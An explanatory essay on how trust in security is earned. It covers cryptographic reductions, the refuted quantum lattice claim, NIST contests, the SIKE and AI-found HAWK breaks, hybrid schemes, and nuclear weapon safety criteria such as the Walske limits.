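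OAEP and OCB2 support the critics' warning that an accepted proof may be wrong, or may show less than its readers believe. But they also support the defenders. Shoup could locate the error in OAEP's proof because Bellare and Rogaway had written down what they claimed and why. If a designer says only that nobody has broken his cipher, a critic has no argument to check and has to attack the cipher itself. Reductions meet the standard that Yudkowsky's character Coral set for a safety-story, since each assumption is specific enough that someone could show it to be false. The critics are still right that the word "provable" overstates the assurance if a reader forgets the assumptions.

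### Simon's claimed quantum algorithm

A reduction is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If a method for solving one problem can also be used to solve another, a breakthrough on the first threatens every scheme that relies on the second. In August 2026, such a breakthrough seemed about to threaten much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

Most of that encryption relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A common assumption is that learning with errors (LWE) is hard to solve. LWE is the problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations whose results are all slightly off. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005, together with an unusually reassuring reduction. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) explains that anyone who can solve random LWE problems can also, with a quantum computer, find approximate solutions to standard problems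 on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Two American standards published in 2024, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use a more structured version of LWE.

Regev had earlier found a reduction that worried defenders. It shows that a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would also solve a lattice problem, and later researchers connected a variant of the coset problem to LWE. In the dihedral coset problem, the solver receives many quantum states, each combining two numbers, x and x + d, where d is a fixed secret and x changes at random. If the solver measures a state directly, he gets only one of the two numbers, which tells him nothing about d, so he has to process many states together.

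Regev also outlined a way to do this. The solver converts each state into a known random number, called a label, and a quantum bit. The solver then adds up many different selections of labels at once and measures most of the digits of the total. Before reading off a bit of d, the solver has to erase the record of which labels went into the sum. Regev's method does this by solving the subset-sum problem (finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total), which nobody knows how to do quickly. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed to erase the record without solving that problem.

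People took the claim seriously partly because Daniel Simon, who works at Amazon Web Services, had devised the 1994 algorithm that inspired Peter Shor's quantum method of factoring. If Simon was right, a large quantum computer could solve some forms of LWE efficiently. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), the scheme closest to the claim was FrodoKEM, which the French cybersecurity agency accepts as a conservative choice because it uses plain LWE without extra structure. But Simon's draft contained no attack on any deployed scheme, and nobody had shown that the chain of reductions applied to the specific parameters ML-KEM uses. Fernandez distinguishes solving the problem named in a security proof, which removes a reason to trust the scheme, from attacking the scheme itself.

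Most of the draft's proofs were only sketches, and within days the cryptographer Daniel Apon said publicly that one of its main lemmas was false. *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* (Guo and Yang, 2026) proved versions of all four lemmas, but only for an algorithm that divides its samples into two groups in advance, whereas Simon's algorithm divides them according to its own measurements.

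Someone might have filled these gaps in the proof. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *A Fourier-Label Information-Loss Barrier for Dihedral Coset Algorithms*, showed that this would not help, because the algorithm itself cannot work. They had posted a first version nine days after Simon's draft became public. They noticed that, after the adding step, his algorithm makes practically no use of the lower two thirds of each label's bits. Discarding that much of the labels has almost the same effect as measuring the quantum bits, which destroys the information about d. They proved that if an algorithm follows Regev's outline up to that step and keeps only K possible values for each label out of N, it can tell whether d is odd or even with an advantage of at most

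m√(K/N),

where m is the number of states. If the labels have n bits and the algorithm keeps a third of them, this is m/2ⁿᐟ³. For n = 1,000, Simon's method needs at least about 10⁴⁰ states, and the bound is still below 10⁻⁶⁰. Like a security proof, the theorem applies to every possible way of processing what the algorithm has kept. Repeating the algorithm doesn't rescue it either, since Gupte and colleagues showed that it must then either give unreliable answers or take exponentially long.

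They found the general form of the theorem in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol models, and also used them to write a version that a computer can check. Fernandez points out that the computer checked a formal model of the algorithm, and that people still have to judge whether that formal model matches Simon's draft.

Simon defended his claim in a revision dated 7 October, arguing that his algorithm keeps only groups of samples whose measurements were all zero, and that the refutation is wrong about what happens after this selection. Fernandez replies that the theorem already covers selection. If an algorithm keeps only the runs that pass some check, and a run passes with probability p, the selection can multiply the algorithm's advantage by at most about 1/p. Simon estimates that p is around 1/n, so for n = 1,000, selection would raise a bound of 10⁻⁶⁰ only to about 10⁻⁵⁷. Later in October,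 Fernandez listed the claim as refuted.

The refutation rules out only algorithms that discard too much of the labels. A different algorithm might still solve the dihedral coset problem, so trust in the lattice standards still depends on people having tried and failed to solve the underlying problems. Those attempts continue. In 2026 the designers of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, withdrew it from the American selection process, and on 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that independent reviewers judged the attack to fall far short of breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

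## Years of public attack on ciphers

Cryptographers' main reason for believing that the problems behind their reductions are hard is that capable people have tried to solve them and failed. Ciphers such as AES, which protects most web traffic, don't have a reduction to a well-known problem, so the record of failed attacks is nearly all the evidence that they are secure.

A cipher's record of surviving attacks means little if the attackers couldn't see its design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, advised armies to use only ciphers that would stay secure if the enemy learned everything about them except the key. An army can replace a stolen key the same day, but replacing a machine that all its troops carry takes much longer. Later cryptographers concluded, as Kerckhoffs had not, that designers should publish their ciphers. They reasoned that if enemies will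 learn the design anyway, secrecy mostly hides it from people who would report its flaws.

The makers of the Mifare Classic, a chip card for bus fares and office doors, ignored this advice and kept its cipher secret from 1994. For more than a decade nobody published an attack, because few experts had seen the cipher. Then researchers photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out the cipher from its circuits. Within about a year, several groups could recover a card's secret keys in minutes or less.

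### How an open competition works

The American standards institute, NIST, chooses ciphers by inviting the public to break them. In 1997 it asked for a replacement for DES, an older standard whose keys computers had become fast enough to guess. Cryptographers from several countries submitted fifteen acceptable designs with full specifications, then attacked each other's. Some designs were broken quickly. Attendees broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and a year later chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became AES.

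NIST now uses the same method to find schemes that can withstand attacks by quantum computers. Each team submits a specification, working code, recommended key sizes and an argument that the scheme is secure. NIST posts everything online, and anyone may announce an attack on a public mailing list. After each round, which lasts a year or more, NIST drops some candidates and lets the remaining teams change their designs. In December 2025, NIST encouraged more people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

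Attackers earn publications, reputation and sometimes money. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a deliberately small version of one candidate, SIKE. Designers often publish such weakened "challenge" versions so that attackers can demonstrate progress long before they can break the real scheme.

A successful attack does not always eliminate a candidate. In February 2026, Le, Bros and colleagues estimated in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* that they could break one version of a signature scheme called SNOVA in about 2¹⁸¹ steps, down from 2³¹⁰ for the best earlier attack. Even 2¹⁸¹ steps are far beyond any computer. Three months later, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) kept SNOVA in the contest. If an attack is more damaging, the team can enlarge the keys, which makes the scheme slower, or withdraw the scheme.

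### Security margins

Cryptographers can also measure fairly directly how close past attackers have come to breaking AES, because the cipher repeats one simple procedure. AES-128, which uses 128-bit keys, scrambles sixteen bytes at a time in ten rounds. In each round it replaces every byte according to a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with part of the key. An attacker can easily recover the key from a version with one or two rounds, but each further round makes every output byte depend on the key in a more complicated way.

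Researchers therefore attack versions with fewer rounds and see how many rounds they can break. The security margin is the number of rounds the deployed cipher has beyond those the best known attack can break. For AES-128, attacks much faster than trying every key reach seven of the ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three. Even the seven-round attacks are impractical, because the best ones require the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times as fast as trying every key.

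When NIST chose Rijndael as AES in 2000, researchers could already attack seven rounds. They have since made that attack much more efficient but have not found a comparable attack on eight rounds. This is more informative than the fact that nobody has broken AES, because it shows that a great deal of work has brought little progress. Another finalist, Serpent, had a wider security margin, with attacks reaching about nine of its 32 rounds, but Rijndael was faster.

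A cipher's margin counts the rounds that known attacks can't break, and a new attack may break several of them at once. The US National Security Agency designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret and published it in 1998. Within months, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. Nobody has published an attack on all 32 that is faster than trying every key, so the agency's experts may have judged the cipher correctly, but outsiders had little reason to rely on a margin of one round.

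### How often surviving schemes fall

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many of the 69 schemes that entered NIST's first post-quantum contest in 2017 had been broken. He called a scheme broken if attackers could defeat its smallest proposed version with less work than finding an AES-128 key. By that standard, 48 percent had been broken. Of the 48 schemes still unbroken after the first round, which took about a year, 25 percent were later broken. Of the 28 submissions that NIST picked for the second round, 36 percent were later broken.

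The experts' choices did worse than the unbroken schemes as a whole. One possible reason is that attackers concentrate on schemes still in the running, so some of the discarded ones may have flaws nobody has looked for. Contests also reward speed, which designers can gain by choosing small keys that leave little security margin. Bernstein's definition of "broken" is also strict, and includes schemes that are somewhat weaker than promised as well as those a laptop can defeat. Still, a scheme that had survived a year of public attack had about a one in four chance of being broken in the next four years.

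Researchers have also broken standards that were already deployed. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions that software makers used for years to detect altered files and forged certificates. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found two inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and attackers later used this weakness to pass off the Flame malware as Microsoft software. Wang's group found a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and other researchers carried out a practical one in 2017. According to *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns*, a post on NIST's mailing list, Microsoft took almost ten years to finish retiring SHA-1.

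### SIKE and the theorem from 1997

SIKE had one of the longest clean records in the post-quantum contest. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind it in 2011 to let two people agree on a secret key. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes it as a walk through a huge network in which every point is an elliptic curve, a type of equation, and every link is a way of turning one curve into another. Alice takes a secret walk and publishes the curve where she stops, and Bob does the same, so an eavesdropper sees the two curves but not the walks. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's curve, and both arrive at the same curve, which becomes their key.

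To make the second walk possible, Alice and Bob also have to publish what their first walks did to certain points on the starting curve. Cryptographers had always been uneasy about this, but nobody had managed to use this information to attack the recommended version. In 2021 Craig Costello, one of SIKE's designers, marked its tenth anniversary with the paper *The Case for SIKE*, which argued that the underlying problem had come to look harder over the decade. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of study in July 2022.

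On 30 July, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) showed how to recover the secret walk. Thomas Decru had been trying to extend SIDH's method to another kind of cryptography, and when that failed he wondered whether his approach could break SIDH instead. He and Wouter Castryck searched the literature and found a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. They turned it into an attack within a day or two.

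In SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed as a standard, Bob's walk corresponds to a 137-digit number in base 3, so there are about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possible walks. The attack finds the digits one or two at a time. For each guess, the attacker combines two curves into a surface and uses Bob's extra information to follow a path through a network of such surfaces. Kani's theorem implies that a correct guess leads to a surface that splits into two curves again. According to the counts in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), fewer than one surface in 10¹²⁹ splits in this way, so a wrong guess will practically never lead to one. The attacker therefore learns at once whether each guess is right, and can find the whole walk with a few hundred tests instead of searching through all 2 × 10⁶⁵ possibilities.

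The first version of the attack broke SIKEp434 in about an hour on one processor core, and Castryck and Decru later reduced this to about ten minutes. Longer keys helped little. According to Sutherland, the largest version of SIKE took about 20 hours, and Microsoft's $50,000 challenge took less than five minutes. The safety margin from longer keys protects against faster versions of known attacks, but not against a method whose running time hardly grows with key length.

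Kani's theorem had been in print for fourteen years when Jao and De Feo proposed their scheme, but nobody applied it to SIKE for another eleven years. Kristin Lauter, who helped develop this branch of cryptography and had worked on the surfaces, told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not making the connection.

### HAWK and the missing symmetry

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI model had found the decisive flaw in another candidate, HAWK. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It uses lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points described earlier. A lattice has many descriptions, some with short, nearly perpendicular directions and others with long, tangled ones. HAWK's secret key is a description with short directions, and the public key reveals only one with long directions. Recovering the secret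 key from the public key seemed computationally infeasible.

HAWK also had a security proof. It showed that forging a signature is at least as hard as solving a problem in which the attacker receives many short steps between points of the lattice and has to find one more. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that immediately turns one short step into another, which makes the problem easy. This did not let them forge signatures, but the proof had relied on the problem being hard. The designers changed the definition of the problem so that steps produced by this symmetry no longer count.

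In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that another symmetry would do more damage. An attacker who knew a suitable one could search a lattice of half the size, which would halve HAWK's security in bits. Van Gent and Pulles knew of no such symmetry and thought the corrected assumption was sound. Pulles presented the result at NIST's conference that September. NIST moved HAWK into its third round in May 2026, after about two years of expert review, but named the scheme's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge for the next stage. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, found that another claim in HAWK's specification was false. The scheme lacks some of its promised protection against people who register specially made public keys.

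Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas and ran calculations. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it. Their human supervisor, who knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, mostly advised them on organising the work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

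HAWK builds its lattices from a special number, ζ, whose powers are evenly spaced around a circle. Replacing ζ with −ζ in every formula preserves all the rules of arithmetic. Mythos used this swap to find a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had warned about. Straznickas and Weis (2026) explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can compute a second lattice from the public key, and that one of its shortest vectors reveals the symmetry. The attacker can find that vector with a method Léo Ducas had already published, then apply van Gent and Pulles's result to recover a working key. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, the hardest step is finding shortest vectors in 257 dimensions, compared with 1,024 dimensions for the original lattice.

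Anthropic estimated that the attack reduces the number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a challenge version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* notes that the technical paper starts from 2⁶² instead, so the exact factor is uncertain. The attack is easy to check by running it. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, after which the attacker has a key that signs messages as validly as the original.

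Nobody can carry out the attack on the full versions. Straznickas and Weis estimated that it reduces the work from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ elementary operations for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to break HAWK-512. But after the attack, HAWK-512 fell far short of NIST's lowest security level, which requires a scheme to be about as hard to break as finding an AES-128 key, or roughly 2¹⁴³ such operations.

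Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped to verify it. Anthropic published the result on 28 July, and the team withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News, the team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the blocks an attacker has to search, and this size largely determines how much computation is needed. The team said simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Its main attraction had been that it was small and fast.

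The attack required little new mathematics. Most of its parts were in print, van Gent and Pulles had described the missing one, and NIST had asked people to examine the same assumption. Yet fourteen months passed before anyone published the last step. A second, weaker AI-assisted attack appeared at almost the same time, in a preprint dated 17 July. Hengyi Luo, who had helped to refute HAWK's first assumption in 2024, produced it by a different route with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The discovery therefore probably did not depend on a particular model or a lucky run.

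### The same model's attack on AES

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attack AES-128, with a much smaller result. At first the model kept answering that there was nothing to find in the most heavily studied cipher of its kind, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. It then improved the best known attack on seven rounds, which dated from 2013. In that attack, the attacker fills a large table with fingerprints of what can happen in the middle of the cipher, guesses some bytes of the key, and looks for a match. Mythos found a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one of the guessed bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try that byte's 256 possible values.

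Anthropic put the improvement in the calculation at between 200 and 800 times, depending on how running time is measured. But the attacker still has to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encrypted messages, which was already the most demanding part of the attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that a version which balances the calculation against the number of messages takes about 2⁹⁶ steps where the 2013 attack took 2⁹⁹, an improvement of between six and seven times. By comparison, the work needed to break HAWK-512 fell by a factor of about four trillion. The AES attack still stops at seven rounds, so the security margin in rounds did not change.

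HAWK and AES differ in structure as well as age. The owner of a HAWK key needs a mathematical shortcut that outsiders lack, so the scheme must contain a regular structure, which an attacker may find a way to exploit. AES needs no such shortcut, so its designers could mix several unrelated kinds of operation to leave as little regularity as possible. Researchers have been looking for what remains since the 1990s.

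The AES result is also less certain. Nobody can run the attack, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. They were more confident about an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and recovers a key on a desktop computer within hours. The full cipher remains unbroken, but the result shows that an attack on a reduced version can go from impossible to easy while the safety margin, counted in rounds, stays the same.

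CryptanalysisBench, which researchers from Anthropic, ETH Zurich and three other universities released in July 2026, uses 191 tasks to test how well AI models can break cryptographic schemes. The Hacker News reports that the five models tested broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes in the easier group. In a harder group, each broke between six and twelve schemes at full strength. Two Claude models independently recovered the key of SpoC, an encryption design from an earlier NIST contest, after only two queries. Another found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a candidate in the first post-quantum contest, and built a working attack from it. Neither scheme had become a standard, and researchers have less reason to study a losing candidate. The fact that nobody had broken SpoC before these attacks therefore did not show whether it was strong or had just received little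 study.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

HAWK's failure did not affect the main lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because they rely on different problems. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about those problems, with results from an unreleased version of Claude. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which are built from repeating blocks so that a short key can describe them. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, which lacks this structure. In June, Bernstein had drawn attention on his cr.yp.to blog (2026) to a statement in the official analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, that the best known attacks did not use this structure.

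One of Anthropic's papers describes a quantum algorithm that does use it. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the algorithm solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time therefore grows far more slowly with lattice size than the exponential rate designers had counted on. At the sizes in use, however, the attack is infeasible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, examined the papers before publication. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. Older attacks are also infeasible but would take far fewer operations.

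ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain strength by using more blocks of a fixed size. The algorithm would matter more if designers tried to strengthen them by enlarging the blocks. The panel expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether it would ever become efficient enough to threaten real keys. In the four papers, the panel found no new attack for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices. IT-Administrator mentions separate recent attacks that do run on ordinary computers, take slightly less than exponential time, and build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

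The other three papers support the security of unstructured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, although it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest schemes of their kind. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT said that people would trust cryptography more after the best AI models had attempted to break it. Scott Aaronson worried that later technology might exploit the weakness, and spoke of "enormous volatility".

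Anthropic published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Martin reports that by 1 December no human mathematicians had independently checked them, and only AI models had compared the computer-checked statements with the papers.

### What survival is evidence of

How long a cipher has survived is a poor measure of its strength. A better measure, as with red teams, is how likely past attackers were to find a flaw if there was one. SIKE lasted eleven years, but few of the people studying it knew the relevant theory of surfaces, so they would probably have missed a flaw that depended on that theory. Hundreds of specialists have attacked AES with many different methods, so they would have been more likely to notice a serious weakness.

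How strongly a cipher's survival suggests that it is secure therefore depends on the skill and effort of the people who tried to break it. When a new kind of attacker appears, the old record becomes weaker evidence, because earlier attackers may have missed flaws that the new one would find. AI models can read the literature of several fields and pursue hundreds of unpromising ideas at a price that many organisations can afford. This somewhat weakens the evidence from AES's record, but less than it weakens the evidence for a factory controller's cipher that three engineers designed and nobody else examined. That cipher may have gone unbroken only because attacking it was not worth an expert's time.

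A new attacker's failure can also be evidence that a cipher is secure. Mythos worked on AES for about a week without getting past seven rounds. This is weak evidence that the remaining three are sound, because the researchers had asked for a publishable improvement, not a break of the full cipher. Failed attacks can count as evidence only if people hear about them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* concludes that AI laboratories will have to report what they tried, what resisted and how much effort they spent. Anthropic's July article describes its successful attacks in detail but does not list the schemes that withstood the model.

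Cryptographers can reasonably argue that public review worked for HAWK and SIKE. NIST holds its contests to expose weak schemes before people depend on them, and it had not yet standardized either scheme. Anthropic called the HAWK attack "cryptography research working as intended", and Jao said of SIKE that "at least it got broken now". HAWK also had about two more years of review ahead, and people might have found the flaw in that time without AI.

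This reply defends the contests, but it does not show that the winners are secure. That would require reviewers to catch nearly all serious flaws before a scheme becomes a standard. Bernstein's percentages imply that attackers had found 33 breaks by 2023, only 21 of them during the first round. Others were found in later rounds, and the standards have had much more study than the average entry, so their risk is surely lower than one in four. Nobody knows how much lower, because the missed flaws can't be counted.

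### Combining schemes and keeping them replaceable

Because a scheme that has survived years of attack may still be broken, cryptographers often combine two. In a hybrid connection, two computers agree on one secret with ML-KEM and another with an older elliptic-curve scheme, then hash both into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both schemes to read the messages. Google and Cloudflare paired SIKE with an elliptic-curve scheme when they tested it on real browser connections in 2019. The 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose that traffic because the elliptic-curve scheme still protected it. Martin reports that ML-KEM now protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually alongside an older scheme.

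A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half, leaving ML-KEM as the only protection. The review group therefore recommended combining schemes that rely on different kinds of mathematics, and asked NIST to standardise a wider variety even if some are less efficient. Some engineers would rather use ML-KEM alone, which is simpler. The cr.yp.to blog objected that they had not shown the risk of failure to be low enough to justify dropping the elliptic-curve half, which adds little overhead and is already widely used.

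The group also advised organisations to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, argues that cryptographers already plan for their algorithms to become obsolete, and that the alarmed public overlooked this in November. Microsoft's experience with SHA-1 suggests that replacement is slow in practice. MeriTalk reports that American agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else.

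Replacing a broken scheme works better for signatures than for encryption. Once computers stop accepting a broken signature scheme, new forgeries are useless. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone breaks the scheme, and switching to a better scheme doesn't protect messages that were already recorded.

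## Always/never design requirements for nuclear weapons

Cryptographers learn how strong a cipher is by publishing it and letting people attack it. Nuclear weapons engineers can't do this, because the designs are secret and a single failure could destroy a city. They also have to prevent two opposite kinds of failure. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorised its use, and must never detonate otherwise. People in the field call this the always/never rule, and use "surety" to mean safety, security and control together.

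### How a safety device can stop a weapon from working

To set off a nuclear weapon, an electrical signal has to reach the detonators in the high explosive that surrounds the nuclear material. A designer can add a switch to the circuit to make it less likely that an accident will send this signal, but the switch may stick when the crew wants to fire the weapon.

Suppose each switch in a weapon's firing circuit closes by mistake in one accident in a thousand and fails to close in one authorised use in a thousand. If the designer connects three switches in series, so that all must close to complete the circuit, and they fail independently, all three will close by mistake in only one accident in a billion. But about three authorised uses in a thousand will fail, compared with one for a single switch. If the designer connects them in parallel, so that any one of them can complete the circuit,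 the weapon will almost never fail to fire, but an accident will be about three times as likely to complete the circuit as with a single switch.

This conflict led to disputes between weapon designers and the military. As Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wanted in the late 1950s to fit missile warheads with switches that would close only when they sensed a launch. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*, an October 1961 report that was later declassified, argued that good design could make weapons much safer with little loss of readiness, and that the military could more reasonably keep safer weapons on high alert.

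The "always" and "never" requirements conflict less once an accident has happened. Weapons engineers call a fire, crash or lightning strike an abnormal environment, in which a weapon must stay safe but need not work. A designer may therefore let a severe accident ruin the weapon. Engineers based much of their approach to safety on this freedom, but only after a series of accidents had shown that they needed a new approach.

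### The accidents

At first, crews carried the nuclear core separately and put it into the weapon shortly before use. A crash could set off the high explosive, but without the core there could be no nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside the weapon during manufacture. This made the weapon quicker to use and easier to maintain, and it allowed engineers to put warheads on long-range missiles, where nobody could insert a core in flight. Because the core was now always inside the weapon, preventing an accidental nuclear explosion depended on switches.

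Weaver describes how accidents could defeat a weapon's safety switches. A small motor turned the "ready/safe" switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. The crew was supposed to supply that voltage by operating a control, but in a crash a loose wire could supply it too. Other switches closed when they sensed the acceleration or air pressure of a falling bomb, and a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

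On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down by parachute and landed with little damage. The bomber's breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a ready/safe switch, was still set to "safe" and kept the firing signal from reaching the explosive. In a 1969 memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. He added that people had found the same kind of switch in the armed position on other weapons in flight, because of shorted wires or human error.

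The Goldsboro accident counts as a success in a record of accidents without nuclear detonations, even though only one of the bomb's safeguards still worked. Nine months later, Sandia's engineers wrote in a report that nobody should assume the chance of an accident arming a weapon was negligible, though they judged it relatively small.

More accidents followed. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which their designers had not anticipated (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). In January 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. The United States shipped home about 1,400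 tons of contaminated soil and plants. Two years later, another B-52 with four bombs crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland, contaminating the sea ice. The next day, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. After some of them, the military told the public that the chances of one were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". Statistically, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion show only that the chance is probably below 9 percent per accident. Even that limit is too low, because in many of the early accidents the core was not in the weapon.

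### The burned circuit boards

In 1968 Sandia formed a group to assess weapon safety independently of the designers, and a supervisor named Stan Spray led a study of how weapons behave in accidents. The group decided that it could not meaningfully estimate risk from the accident record. Too few weapons had been in accidents, there were too many possible kinds of accident, and nobody knew how the safety devices would behave in most of them.

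The engineers therefore began to burn, crush and electrify the components. Designers had been relying on unchecked assumptions, such as that soldered joints would separate in a fire, or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. In the experiments, circuit boards melted and made new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The group displayed the damaged parts in what it called the "burned board room" and showed them to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. Weaver reports that engineers had a new plan for nuclear safety within two years.

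These tests settled the question because their results were bad. If a hundred boards had failed harmlessly, the engineers still would not have known what the next one would do in a different fire.

### The Walske criteria

Officials also lacked an agreed standard for how safe a weapon had to be. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended a maximum annual chance of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, some agencies calculated the chance that an accident would cause a detonation, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a weapon's whole life.

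Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, ended this confusion in a letter of 14 March 1968. His limits apply before the weapon receives the "pre-arm" signal, which has to arrive before arming can begin. They are known as the Walske criteria:

- In normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion (1 in 10⁹) per weapon lifetime.
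- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million (1 in 10⁶) per weapon exposure or accident.
- Every weapon must be one-point safe. If the high explosive detonates starting from any single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Normal environments are the conditions of storage, transport and use that a weapon should survive in full working order, such as a fall of up to two inches in its container. One-point safety is a separate requirement because a bullet or a crash can set off the explosive without any electrical signal, as happened at Palomares. A nuclear explosion normally requires the weapon's explosive to go off at several points in a precise pattern.

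The limits are strict. If 5,000 weapons each only just met the standard for normal environments, the chance that any of them would ever detonate by accident in those environments would be about 1 in 200,000. If 32 accidents each involved one weapon that only just met the standard for abnormal environments, the chance that any of them would cause a detonation would be about 1 in 31,000.

All three limits remain in force. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, contains them in nearly the same words. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) adds looser limits for the last stages before use, when the military accepts a higher risk of accident so that the weapon will work. Between a missile's launch and the final arming signal, the limit for its warhead is one in 10,000. After an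 aircraft's crew sends a bomb the pre-arm signal, the limit for a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft is one in 1,000.

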